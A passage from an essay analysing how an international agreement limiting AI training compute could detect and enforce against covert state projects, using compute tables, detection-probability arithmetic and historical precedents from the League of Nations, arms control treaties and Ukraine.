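The table shows how quickly hidden chip stocks of various sizes could complete each of two training runs, if all the chips worked together at half their top speed. The smaller run is the largest that MIRI's draft would allow anyone. The larger run is roughly twice the size of the highest independent estimates for models released in 2025.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
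|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 6 years |
| 500,000 | 67 minutes | 46 days |
| 1.5 million | 22 minutes | 15 days |

Even at the low end of the MIRI researcher's guess, the hidden chips could break MIRI's limit in a weekend. The case for the draft therefore depends on there being too few hidden chips to reach superintelligence, and the difference between 10,000 and 500,000 chips matters a great deal for that.

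The advantage a hidden stock of chips gives also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, the monitored companies keep improving their models with at least a hundred times as much compute as a covert project, which starts behind and has to overtake them. Under a freeze, the best permitted models stop improving, so a much smaller project could pass them. One of Plan A's authors agrees that a project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one under a long shutdown.

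### Staying hidden for long enough

A covert project succeeds only if it reaches its goal before anyone discovers it. Suppose the other side has a 30% chance of discovering it in any given year. The project then has a 70% chance of staying secret for one year and about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of staying secret for five. The next table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
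|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

A project's share of compute affects how many years the work takes, and so which column applies. If a project facing a 30% yearly risk of discovery had enough chips to finish in five years instead of ten, its chance of finishing undiscovered would rise from 3% to 17%. To gain as much through better secrecy alone, it would have to cut the yearly risk from 30% to about 16%. Keeping the hidden share small is as useful as searching harder, and each makes the other more effective.

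The calculation assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Some states hide projects better than others, so a project that has escaped notice for three years is probably one of the well-hidden ones. Suppose half of all covert projects face a 50% yearly risk of being found and half face a 10% risk. The average risk in the first year is still 30%, but the chance that a random project survives five years is 31%, nearly double the earlier figure. A few years without a discovery should therefore reassure the other side less than the simple calculation suggests.

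Plan A predicts that a covert project would be slow. In the branch it describes, the Chinese project would not build AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything until about 2043, whereas an unrestricted race would have reached that point around 2031. Plan A attributes the delay mainly to compute. The project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about 100 million were doing AI research worldwide in 2029, 200 times as many. The delay is much less than 200-fold, so the model does not treat speed as simply proportional to compute.

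The scenario puts the chance that the project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One of its authors has separately estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. On these figures, the agreement is far more likely to fail through open breakdown than through a secret success.

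A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that the conclusion about cheating does not follow. China might gain simply because the deal slows the United States, whatever happens to the secret project, so even a small chance of the project succeeding would be a bonus. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A government deciding whether to cheat compares the possible gain with the penalty for being caught, and a 10% chance of overtaking every rival is worth a lot if that penalty is small. Low odds of success can therefore deter only a state that expects a serious penalty.

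Other critics doubt that compute will remain so important. The human brain may run on something like 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of one H100. If somebody found a method as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million hidden chips could run an enormous number of artificial researchers. Plan A replies that such advances have been rare and that people have long searched for brain-like methods without success. Its argument is weaker on published research, because the openness it requires of companies would give covert projects every new algorithm. To limit the damage, Plan A calls for progress to come mainly from bigger computers, which a covert project cannot copy.

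Time eventually favours the cheater. Astral Codex Ten, which supports Plan A, estimates that a hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. It also warns that if the compute needed for dangerous training falls far enough, agreements between states that distrust each other will become impossible. Plan A expresses the hope that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring technology will let each side rule out a covert project. Nobody has yet built a lie detector good enough for that, and Plan A reports that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

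### How long weapons programmes stayed hidden

The 30% in these examples is only an illustration. Hidden weapons programmes give a rough idea of what a realistic figure might be.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
| Soviet biological weapons, after the ban took effect | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |
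| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 | About 2 years | An Iranian opposition group |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | September 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence |

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its declared nuclear material regularly throughout the 1980s. Some of the secret work went on at Tuwaitha, the very site they were visiting, in buildings that they had no right to enter. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors with much wider powers later found about twenty. Even those inspectors needed until 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had also made biological weapons, which need far less equipment. (Intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they reported Iraqi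 weapons that no longer existed.)

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most troubling precedent, because a great power ran it while bound by an agreement it had helped write. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people at many sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ban, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The West got a clear picture only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

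If 30,000 people worked on the programme for fourteen years and one senior insider defected to the West, the rate was about one defection per 420,000 person-years. The one-in-a-thousand rate used earlier would then be hundreds of times too high for a state like the Soviet Union. Whistleblowers are likely to be much better at uncovering an American covert project than a Chinese one, so relying on them would suit a Chinese government negotiating an agreement but not an American one.

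Iran hid its two plants for less time, perhaps because foreign intelligence services were already watching the country closely. But its work on enrichment technology stayed secret for longer than the plants did. That work began in 1985, and the IAEA did not learn of it until the plant at Natanz came to light.

The four programmes stayed hidden for a combined total of about 28 years, which is one exposure every seven years, or a yearly rate of about 14%. At that rate, a project would have a 46% chance of lasting five years and a 21% chance of lasting ten. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the list omits any programme that was never exposed, so the true rate could be lower. An AI regime could detect projects faster because it would ask states to let foreigners track every machine the work required, which none of these states had agreed to. But an AI project leaves fewer physical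 traces. IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop in 2003 even after Iran had renovated it, and a data centre that has finished a training run contains nothing comparable.

### Germany's secret rearmament

The League also had to deal with Germany's hidden weapons programme, which resembles a covert AI project more closely than the invasions of Manchuria and Abyssinia do. Germany broke an agreement in secret, often under civilian cover, and at first the breach harmed nobody.

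The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany to have tanks, military aircraft, submarines or a general staff. From 1920 an Allied commission with officers stationed in Germany checked whether Germany was complying. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, but they also knew that Germany was cheating. After a general inspection in the autumn of 1924, they reported so many violations that the Allies refused to end their occupation of the Cologne area on 10 January 1925, the date the treaty had set.

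Much of the forbidden work took place abroad, where the commission had no authority. The Soviet Union secretly let German pilots train at Lipetsk from 1925 and German tank officers train near Kazan from 1929. German shipyards founded a design office in The Hague in 1922 that drew submarines for foreign navies. The boats that Finland and Spain built to its plans served as prototypes for Germany's own. Lipetsk trained little more than a hundred fighter pilots in eight years, but the work abroad kept Germany's designs and skills up to date while it was unable to build in quantity. A covert AI research group with a few chips might similarly develop its methods until it could get many more.

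On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on Germany's military dealings with the Soviet Union. On 12 December the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors from Germany. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced the dealings in the German parliament on 16 December, and the cabinet fell the next day. The inspectors left at the end of January 1927. Britain, France and Germany had settled Germany's western borders at Locarno in 1925, Germany had recently joined the League, and the Allied governments valued the better relations more than the inspections.

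The League still had the power to investigate. Article 213 of the treaty obliged Germany to give "every facility" for any investigation that the Council thought necessary, and the Council could order one by majority vote. The unanimity rule that paralysed the League under Article 11 did not apply, so Germany could not have blocked an investigation even after taking a permanent seat on the Council. The Council drew up procedures in 1924 but never used them. Calling for an investigation would have amounted to a public accusation, and reluctance to make one may also explain why no state has asked for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

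Germans who revealed illegal rearmament risked prison. In March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article about secret military aviation, and in 1931 a court sentenced both its author and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison.

After Hitler took power in 1933, Germany expanded its forces too fast to hide them. French ministers considered putting a dossier of German violations before the League and decided against it. In November 1934 the British government gave the House of Commons an estimate of the size of the German air force, which the treaty banned. Germany itself acknowledged the air force in early March 1935. On 16 March, more than eight years after the *Manchester Guardian*'s report, Hitler brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, with more than five times the permitted number of men.

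In its note of protest, Britain also asked whether its foreign secretary could still visit Berlin as planned, and he went a week later. On 17 April the League Council passed a resolution, proposed by Britain, France and Italy, that condemned Germany for breaking the treaty but imposed no penalty. Many people in Britain had come to think the limits were unfair, and no country could yet claim that Germany had attacked it. On 18 June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% as large as Britain's, including submarines. Germany had launched its first new submarine three days earlier.

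## Proving the breach to other governments

Allied inspectors knew by 1924 that Germany was breaking the Versailles limits, but the League Council did not condemn Germany until 1935. A government may learn of a breach from a single well-placed agent or intercepted message, but to prove it to other governments, it has to give them evidence they can check. The accused will dispute that evidence, and some governments may not want to be convinced, since they would then be expected to act.

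### Seventeen months over Manchuria

Japan's conquest of Manchuria was easy to detect, yet the League took seventeen months to rule on it. China appealed to the Council under Article 11 on 21 September 1931. Japan's delegate replied that his government had no territorial designs and that its troops were already withdrawing to the railway zone as quickly as the safety of Japanese residents allowed. On 30 September the Council noted these assurances and adjourned for two weeks. Japanese aircraft bombed Jinzhou during the adjournment. In October the other members backed a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw, and Japan voted against it. *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933) records that the Council's president called the resolution "adopted unanimously except for one vote", but Article 11 required unanimity, so Japan's vote defeated it.

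China had asked for a neutral commission of inquiry in September. Japan proposed one on 21 November, after its troops had captured Tsitsihar in the north. The terms suited Japan, because the commission could only advise and could not interfere with either side's military arrangements. The Council agreed on 10 December. The table shows the number of days since the explosion at Mukden.

| Stage | Finished | Days taken | Meanwhile in Manchuria |
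|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a commission and its members | 14 January 1932 | 118 | Japan took Tsitsihar and Jinzhou |
| Getting to Manchuria | 20 April 1932 | 97 | Japan took Harbin and set up Manchukuo |
| Investigating, writing and publishing | 2 October 1932 | 165 | Japan recognised Manchukuo |
| Debating the report | 24 February 1933 | 145 | Japan took Hailar and attacked Jehol |

The European members sailed on 3 February, met their American colleague in New York and reached Tokyo on 29 February. They heard about the founding of Manchukuo in Kyoto. They then spent seven weeks interviewing people in Japan and China, and lost some of that time because the new authorities in Manchuria objected to the Chinese official who was to accompany them. They spent about six weeks of the seventeen months in Manchuria.

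In July 1932 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported to Washington that none of the five commissioners doubted Japan's guilt. But the French member, General Claudel, insisted that the commission's report should not call Japan the aggressor, and the published text did not. The signatures of five men of five nationalities gave the report authority, but they reached agreement by leaving out their clearest conclusion.

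China had moved the dispute from the Council to the Assembly in February 1932, under Article 15, so Japan could no longer block a decision. TIME's *The League Crushing Verdict* describes the Assembly's vote a year later, in which forty-two members voted for the report and only Japan voted against. Siam abstained, and thirteen others, including Ethiopia, stayed away or did not vote. Japan's chief delegate, Yosuke Matsuoka, then led his delegation out of the hall, and on 27 March Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

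Lack of evidence explains little of the delay over Manchuria. Four years later the Council found against Italy in four days, after Italy's army had crossed a border and the League had already been handling its quarrel with Ethiopia for months. The Manchurian inquiry gave governments that did not want to confront Japan a respectable reason to wait, and the verdict did not change their minds. Within days of the vote, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the House of Commons that Japan's action did not "in the least resemble the invasion by a foreign force of another country", because Japan had exceptional rights to certain strips of territory in Manchuria.

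### Evidence that a government cannot show

Foreign consuls in Mukden could see Japanese soldiers from the street. Evidence of a hidden data centre would probably come from an informant, an intercepted message or a supplier's records. Publishing it would help the offender find the source, a problem political scientists call the disclosure dilemma. Publication can also make other states less willing to comply, because they learn that someone else is cheating.

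The United States faced this problem with the INF Treaty of 1987, in which it and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles of intermediate range. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. It withheld most of the details to protect its intelligence, and first named the missile publicly in late 2017. Its NATO allies did not formally endorse the accusation until December 2018. Russia denied the charge throughout, and the treaty ended in 2019.

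Photographs would be less useful as evidence of secret AI development than they have been for missiles. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and few people doubted what they showed. A photograph of a covert AI project would show a large building with cooling equipment. Even an inspector inside the building would see only rows of chips, which the accused government could claim it used for weather forecasting. Unless the agreement required states to register every chip, the inspector would have to establish what the chips had been computing to prove a breach.

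### What inspectors learn besides

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments seldom agree to let inspectors see everything. Two rivals would usually both be better off without an arms race, and either could calm the other's fear of cheating by opening its territory. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

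A simplified version of their arithmetic shows when that happens. Suppose a secret project costs a government 1 unit, has a 20% chance of succeeding before anyone finds it, and brings in 30 units if it succeeds. The agreement is worth 10 units to the government, which loses them if inspectors catch the project or if it succeeds and everyone sees the result. Before counting that loss, the expected gain from cheating is 20% of 30, minus the cost of 1, which is 5. To offset this gain, the chance of losing the 10 units must be at least 50%. Success accounts for 20 percentage points of that, so the other 30 must come from inspectors catching at least 37.5% of the remaining 80% of projects.

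If success were worth 50 units, the expected gain would be 9, and inspectors would have to catch 87.5% of violations. A government willing to accept inspections that caught 60% could make the first agreement but not this one. If a lead in AI is worth a great deal, as many people expect, an AI regime would need inspections at the intrusive end of the range.

Coe and Vaynman find the same obstacle in the disarmament talks between the wars. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks were, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise at Locarno to help defend it. The naval powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections.

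In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, monitors might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training work itself. From the answers, they could learn how fast the declaring country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings do work for its armed forces.

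Daley adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder. With AI tools, analysts could work out the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments from a series of harmless-looking reports, and future tools might learn still more from the same stored data. The inspected state would therefore hand over less, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state would then use that doubt to demand more access.

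New monitoring methods have a mixed record, though satellite monitoring made the missile agreements of the 1970s possible. A new method seems to help when it shows whether a state is complying but reveals little else. Daley calls this quality "filterability" and says nobody yet knows whether monitors of AI computing could achieve it against a determined state.

His main historical example is the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates the first Soviet offer of three inspections a year to August 1960, when Washington was suggesting twenty. Moscow withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again,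 believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four a year. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean had spoken without an interpreter and insisted he had said eight to ten.

By February 1963 Washington had lowered its demand to seven on-site inspections a year, and Moscow would accept no more than three. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. Detection had improved by then, and *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 comment in The Harvard Crimson, argued that this made the American demand look unwarranted, but the gap remained. In July Khrushchev refused all inspections. The treaty signed in August left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and the United States began preparing larger underground tests the same month.

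Negotiators on AI would face a similar argument over what size of undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how soon and how reliably. Anyone who wanted the talks to fail could keep describing ways to hide a slightly smaller run.

### How much evidence is enough

Some doubt would remain after any inspection. Suppose that governments are cheating in 5% of the cases that monitors examine, and that a test catches 80% of cheats but wrongly flags 10% of innocent governments. In 1,000 cases, the test would flag 40 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 innocent governments. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct, so a government flagged once would probably be innocent.

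A second, independent test would flag 32 of the remaining cheats and nine or ten of the innocent, so a government that set off both alarms would have about a 77% chance of being guilty, but only 64% of cheats would set off both. If monitors ran the test every year and one alarm were enough to convict, a government that never cheated would have a 41% chance of being wrongly convicted at least once within five years. Coe and Vaynman note that the more often this happens, the harder an agreement is to sustain, because keeping to it no longer protects a state from punishment.

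The second alarm helps this much only if it is independent of the first. Any large data centre, including an undeclared commercial one, would give off heat and use a lot of electricity, so detecting one of these signs adds little once monitors have detected the other. Forged sales records for chips would be stronger evidence, since a business with nothing to hide has less reason to forge them.

The American case against Iraq in 2003 made many alarming claims with little independent evidence. On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and defectors' accounts to the Security Council. His claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons relied heavily on one defector, who later admitted making the story up. Coe and Vaynman report that American intelligence agencies had reached their conclusion about Iraq's weapons almost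 entirely by presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so the agencies were not surprised to find little direct evidence and did not treat its absence as a sign of innocence. Many governments, including France, Germany and Russia, were not convinced, and the Council never authorised the invasion that began in March. Investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

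Iraq had also obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that both hid weapons programmes and guarded his life. American officials took this as evidence of weapons. But the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the war. That may be too confident, since some people in Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever inspectors found. Still, a government that turned inspectors away from a data centre might only be protecting military secrets.

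### Who would decide

A joint technical body is the natural judge of a breach, because specialists would understand the evidence best. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compared existing bodies of this kind in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites and report a violation, but it leaves any punishment to the Security Council and the agency's member states. The commission that oversaw New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, decided by consensus, so it could not find against either country without that country's agreement. It had not met for more than a year when the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following month.

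In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union objected to a control system under a single administrator. It wanted a three-man body and a veto over inspections.

A technical body can reach a finding against a smaller state, though not quickly. In April 2020 the inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time they had formally charged a member with breaking the ban on use. The finding took three years, even though there were victims and chemical traces.

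A court would be more independent, but great powers can ignore courts, and the two countries that an AI regime would most need to bind have both defied international rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally against Nicaragua. The United States had already walked out of the case, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and it rejected the tribunal's ruling in 2016.

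In the Security Council, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a finding against themselves or an ally. In November 2017, Russia used its veto to end the mandate of investigators who had been assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria. Article 15 of the League's Covenant was better in this respect because it did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute, but such a rule needs many other members to judge the case. MIRI's proposed Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, so if the accused lost its vote, the accuser would decide alone.

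If no shared body can judge whether a breach occurred, each state judges for itself. It may act on weak evidence, as the United States did with Iraq in 2003, or ignore strong evidence, as the Allies did with Germany in 1926. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, complains that Washington usually avoids calling out violations to protect negotiations.

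Governments have judged breaches for themselves even when a shared procedure was available. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has yet requested a challenge inspection, and the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention without asking for one. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack at Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. But an accuser has reasons to hesitate. It must name a site, which hints at its sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to have been cleared.

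### Agreed records and sensors

An AI regime could still prove some breaches much faster than the League did, because states could settle in advance most of what the Lytton Commission had to find out. Daley proposes that laboratories and data centres keep tamper-evident records, that chips report their own use during training, and that the parties agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP and the records showed 1.2 × 10^24, both governments would have the same figure within hours, and other governments could check it without relying on any country's intelligence agencies.

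The INF Treaty offers a precedent for sensors that reveal little. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home. They later settled on close monitoring of one missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman argue that this change and a new Soviet view of the risks made the treaty possible.

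The agreement could also make it a breach to withhold records. Japan gained time in 1931 by accepting the principle of withdrawal but attaching conditions. If records were due within two days, a government that stalled would be in breach on the third day, whatever its data centre had been doing. Iraq's example suggests that the penalty should be for withholding the records, not for a secret project that may not exist.

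Speed would matter more than with chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state may keep challenge inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they land. Ten thousand H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in about 56 hours. Daley writes that if monitors detect a run only after someone has copied the finished model, they have provided information but no warning.

The equipment would need years of joint testing before rivals trusted it. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban, and Daley doubts that limits on AI can wait that long.

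Records and sensors also cover only the data centres that states declare. The case against a hidden data centre would still start with intelligence that the accuser might not want to show. If the regime required states to register all AI chips, the accuser would only have to tell inspectors which building to search. If the accused government let them in, and they found ten thousand unregistered chips, they could prove the breach in an afternoon.

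## Getting states to act when no victim asks for help

Inspectors who find ten thousand unregistered chips have proved a breach, but other governments must still decide whether stopping it is worth a quarrel with a great power. The states that act lose trade and face retaliation and perhaps war, while every state benefits if the rule holds. In the 1930s China and Ethiopia could ask the League of Nations for help, but a secret AI project may have no specific victim to make that appeal.

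### What collective security requires

Political scientists have tried to list the conditions under which states would keep a promise to act together. In 1960 A. F. K. Organski found five assumptions behind the idea:

1. The members agree which state is the aggressor.
2. They are all equally committed to stopping it, whoever it is.
3. They are all equally free to act against it.
4. Their combined power is enough to defeat it.
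5. The aggressor, knowing this, backs down or loses.

Inis Claude, whose *Swords into Plowshares* (1956) is a classic study of international organisation, thought collective security depended on attitudes as much as power. He believed that citizens must see a war anywhere as a threat to them, and that a government must treat a friend that breaks the rules as it would treat an enemy. He also wanted power to be spread among many states, since a coalition cannot easily deter a state that holds a large share of it. Charles and Clifford Kupchan, who defended collective security in the 1990s, set less demanding conditions. They thought that no state could be stronger than all the others together, that the great powers needed compatible ideas of an acceptable international order, and that their leaders needed some sense of community.

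The next table applies the main conditions to the two conquests and to a covert AI project run by the United States or China.

| Condition | Manchuria | Abyssinia | Covert AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the offender | After seventeen months | Within days | Fast with agreed records, slow without |
| Shared interest in stopping it | Weak | Strong in small states, weak in France | Disputed |
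| Freedom to act | Little, during the Depression | Limited by fear of Germany | Limited by dependence on the offender's technology and trade |
| Enough combined power | Doubtful, with the United States and the Soviet Union outside the League | Yes | Only if the other leading AI power takes part |

The League's members agreed that Italy was the aggressor in Abyssinia and were strong enough to stop it, but they lacked enough interest in doing so. France wanted Italy's help against Germany, so it failed Claude's test of treating friends and enemies alike.

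An AI regime would have more trouble assembling enough power to enforce its limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its database and China about 15%. If either country cheated, a coalition that didn't include the other would have only about 10% of that computing power.

American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* doubts that any collective security system can work, because sovereign states cannot fully bind themselves to act in a hypothetical case that might mean war. That seems too strong, since some alliances have kept such promises. But allies usually know which enemy they are promising to fight, and members of the League did not.

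### What the victims' appeals achieved

Ethiopia first appealed to the League on 3 January 1935, nine months before Italy invaded. Four days later the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, signed an agreement with Mussolini in Rome, which Mussolini took as permission to do as he liked in Ethiopia. Ethiopia appealed again in March, but the Council kept hoping for a negotiated settlement while Italian troopships passed through the Suez Canal.

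The appeals did persuade small states. In October 1935, 50 of the League's 54 members accepted the finding against Italy. Haiti's delegate, Alfred Nemours, warned the others that one day "we may be somebody's Ethiopia". Yugoslavia joined the sanctions although Italy was its largest export market, probably because it too had reason to fear Italy.

Events in China allow a rough test of how much the victim's appeal mattered compared with the enforcers' own interests. In January 1932, four months after the explosion at Mukden, Japanese forces attacked Chinese districts of Shanghai. Most British business investment in China was in that city, and thousands of foreigners lived there. Britain and the United States sent troops and warships to protect their people, and Western diplomats pressed for a ceasefire, which the two sides signed on 5 May. Japanese troops then withdrew. The aggressor and the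 victim were the same as in Manchuria, but the outside powers had something of their own to protect. (Japan may also have been readier to leave because it had not set out to keep Shanghai.)

Italy had already taken Addis Ababa when Haile Selassie, Ethiopia's emperor, addressed the League of Nations Assembly on 30 June 1936. Italian journalists jeered from the gallery as he began. He described aircraft spraying mustard gas on soldiers, villagers, cattle and rivers, and told the delegates that collective security was at stake. He ended by asking, "What reply shall I have to take back to my people?"

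The next day seven small European states, including Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland, announced that they would take into account how incompletely Article 16 had been applied when applying it themselves. In effect they were reserving the right to stay out. On 4 July the Assembly accepted the end of sanctions. Ethiopia had asked for a loan of £10 million to go on resisting, but it cast the only vote for the loan. Twenty-three states voted against and 25 abstained.

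In October 1935, small states that feared being attacked next had a reason to make the League work, because they hoped it would protect them. By July 1936 they expected it to fail, and the same fear gave them a reason not to offend Italy or Germany. Members of an AI regime might change sides in the same way once they thought a violator was going to win.

### What British voters said they would support

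The Peace Ballot measured how far the British public would support action against an aggressor. The League of Nations Union, a pressure group, sent about half a million volunteers door to door with ballot papers and announced the results on 27 June 1935, three months before the invasion. About 11.6 million people answered, some 38% of British adults.

In Britain's Peace Ballot of 1934–35, almost 96% of voters wanted the country to stay in the League of Nations. The last question asked whether other nations should combine to stop a nation that insisted on attacking another. About 10 million people (87%) said yes to economic and other non-military measures, and 0.6 million said no. On military measures, "if necessary", 6.8 million (59%) said yes and 2.4 million said no, while most of the rest left the question blank. Support across the whole country was probably lower, because the organisers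 supported the League and people who disliked it were less likely to fill in the ballot.

Stanley Baldwin's coalition responded by campaigning on support for the League in the November election, and won easily. In December newspapers revealed that the foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, had agreed with Laval to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia. The public reaction was so hostile that Hoare resigned within ten days, but the cabinet still would not risk a war with Italy. The public could punish ministers for an open betrayal more easily than it could make them take a risk. Under limits on AI development, a government that quietly ignored a hidden data centre would probably face less anger, because it would not have abandoned any particular victim.

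### A young norm with awkward exceptions

Japan and Italy broke a promise they had made in August 1928, when they were among the fifteen original signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The pact renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" but contained no means of enforcement. Governments understood it to allow self-defence, and Britain reserved its freedom of action in certain regions it considered vital.

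The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact nevertheless began to change how states treated conquest. By their count, the average state's chance of losing territory to conquest in a given year fell from 1.33% between 1816 and 1928 to 0.17% after 1948. Nuclear weapons, alliances and the decline of empires may account for much of that fall. Even if the pact did matter, its effect came too late for China, because Japan invaded Manchuria only three years after it was signed.

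The governments defending the rule also held the largest empires in the world, which their predecessors had taken by force. Matsuoka, Japan's chief delegate, used this in his last speech to the Assembly. He asked whether Britain would accept international control in Egypt, or the United States in the Panama Canal Zone, as the League proposed for Manchuria.

Italy instead attacked Ethiopia's standing. In September 1935 it gave the League Council a long memorandum, with photographs, portraying Ethiopia as a barbarous country that kept slaves and had forfeited its rights as a member. Slavery did exist there on a large scale. When Ethiopia joined the League in 1923, with Italian support, it promised to suppress slavery, but it made slow progress. Soon after the invasion, the Italian commander proclaimed the abolition of slavery in the territory he had occupied. The Council did not accept any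 of this as an excuse, but Italy's case against slavery gave people who preferred to do nothing a humane-sounding argument.

Both tactics would be available to a state that broke an AI regime. It could point to the medical research its system was doing, or say that the regime served those who wrote it. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models but ban new ones that are just as large, and the companies that own the best existing models are mostly American. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and made a similar complaint that it let five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others.

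An AI regime's norm would also be weaker than the norm against conquest. Even in 1931, most people thought conquest was wrong when an enemy did it, but few people think training a large model is shameful. Companies proudly announce their largest ones.

### Ukraine as a later test

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was about as clear a breach of the norm against conquest as the world is likely to see. It began on a definite date, 24 February 2022, and the victim's president addressed foreign parliaments by video. The norm was more than seventy years old. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on 25 February. On 2 March the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, with 35 abstentions, including China and India.

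Ukraine got far more help than Ethiopia had. The United States and European states gave it enough weapons and money to survive, and the largest givers relative to the size of their economies included Estonia, Lithuania and Denmark, all close to Russia. But most of the 141 states that had voted to condemn the invasion imposed no sanctions. In February 2025, after a change of president, the United States, until then the largest single donor, voted against a General Assembly resolution that blamed Russia. The resolution passed with 93 votes.

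In November 2026, four years and nine months after the invasion, Russia still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine. *APEC Summit* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the war was the main subject when Vladimir Putin met Donald Trump in Shenzhen that month, and that Putin had dropped the idea of negotiating a limited ceasefire after attacks on the Crimean Bridge.

Collective action reversed a conquest in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with the Security Council's approval. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, no veto and no great power willing to defend it. A visible victim therefore seems to help a good deal, mostly by increasing the aid that arrives, but it has not been enough to reverse a great power's gains.

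### Victims of AI agents in 2026

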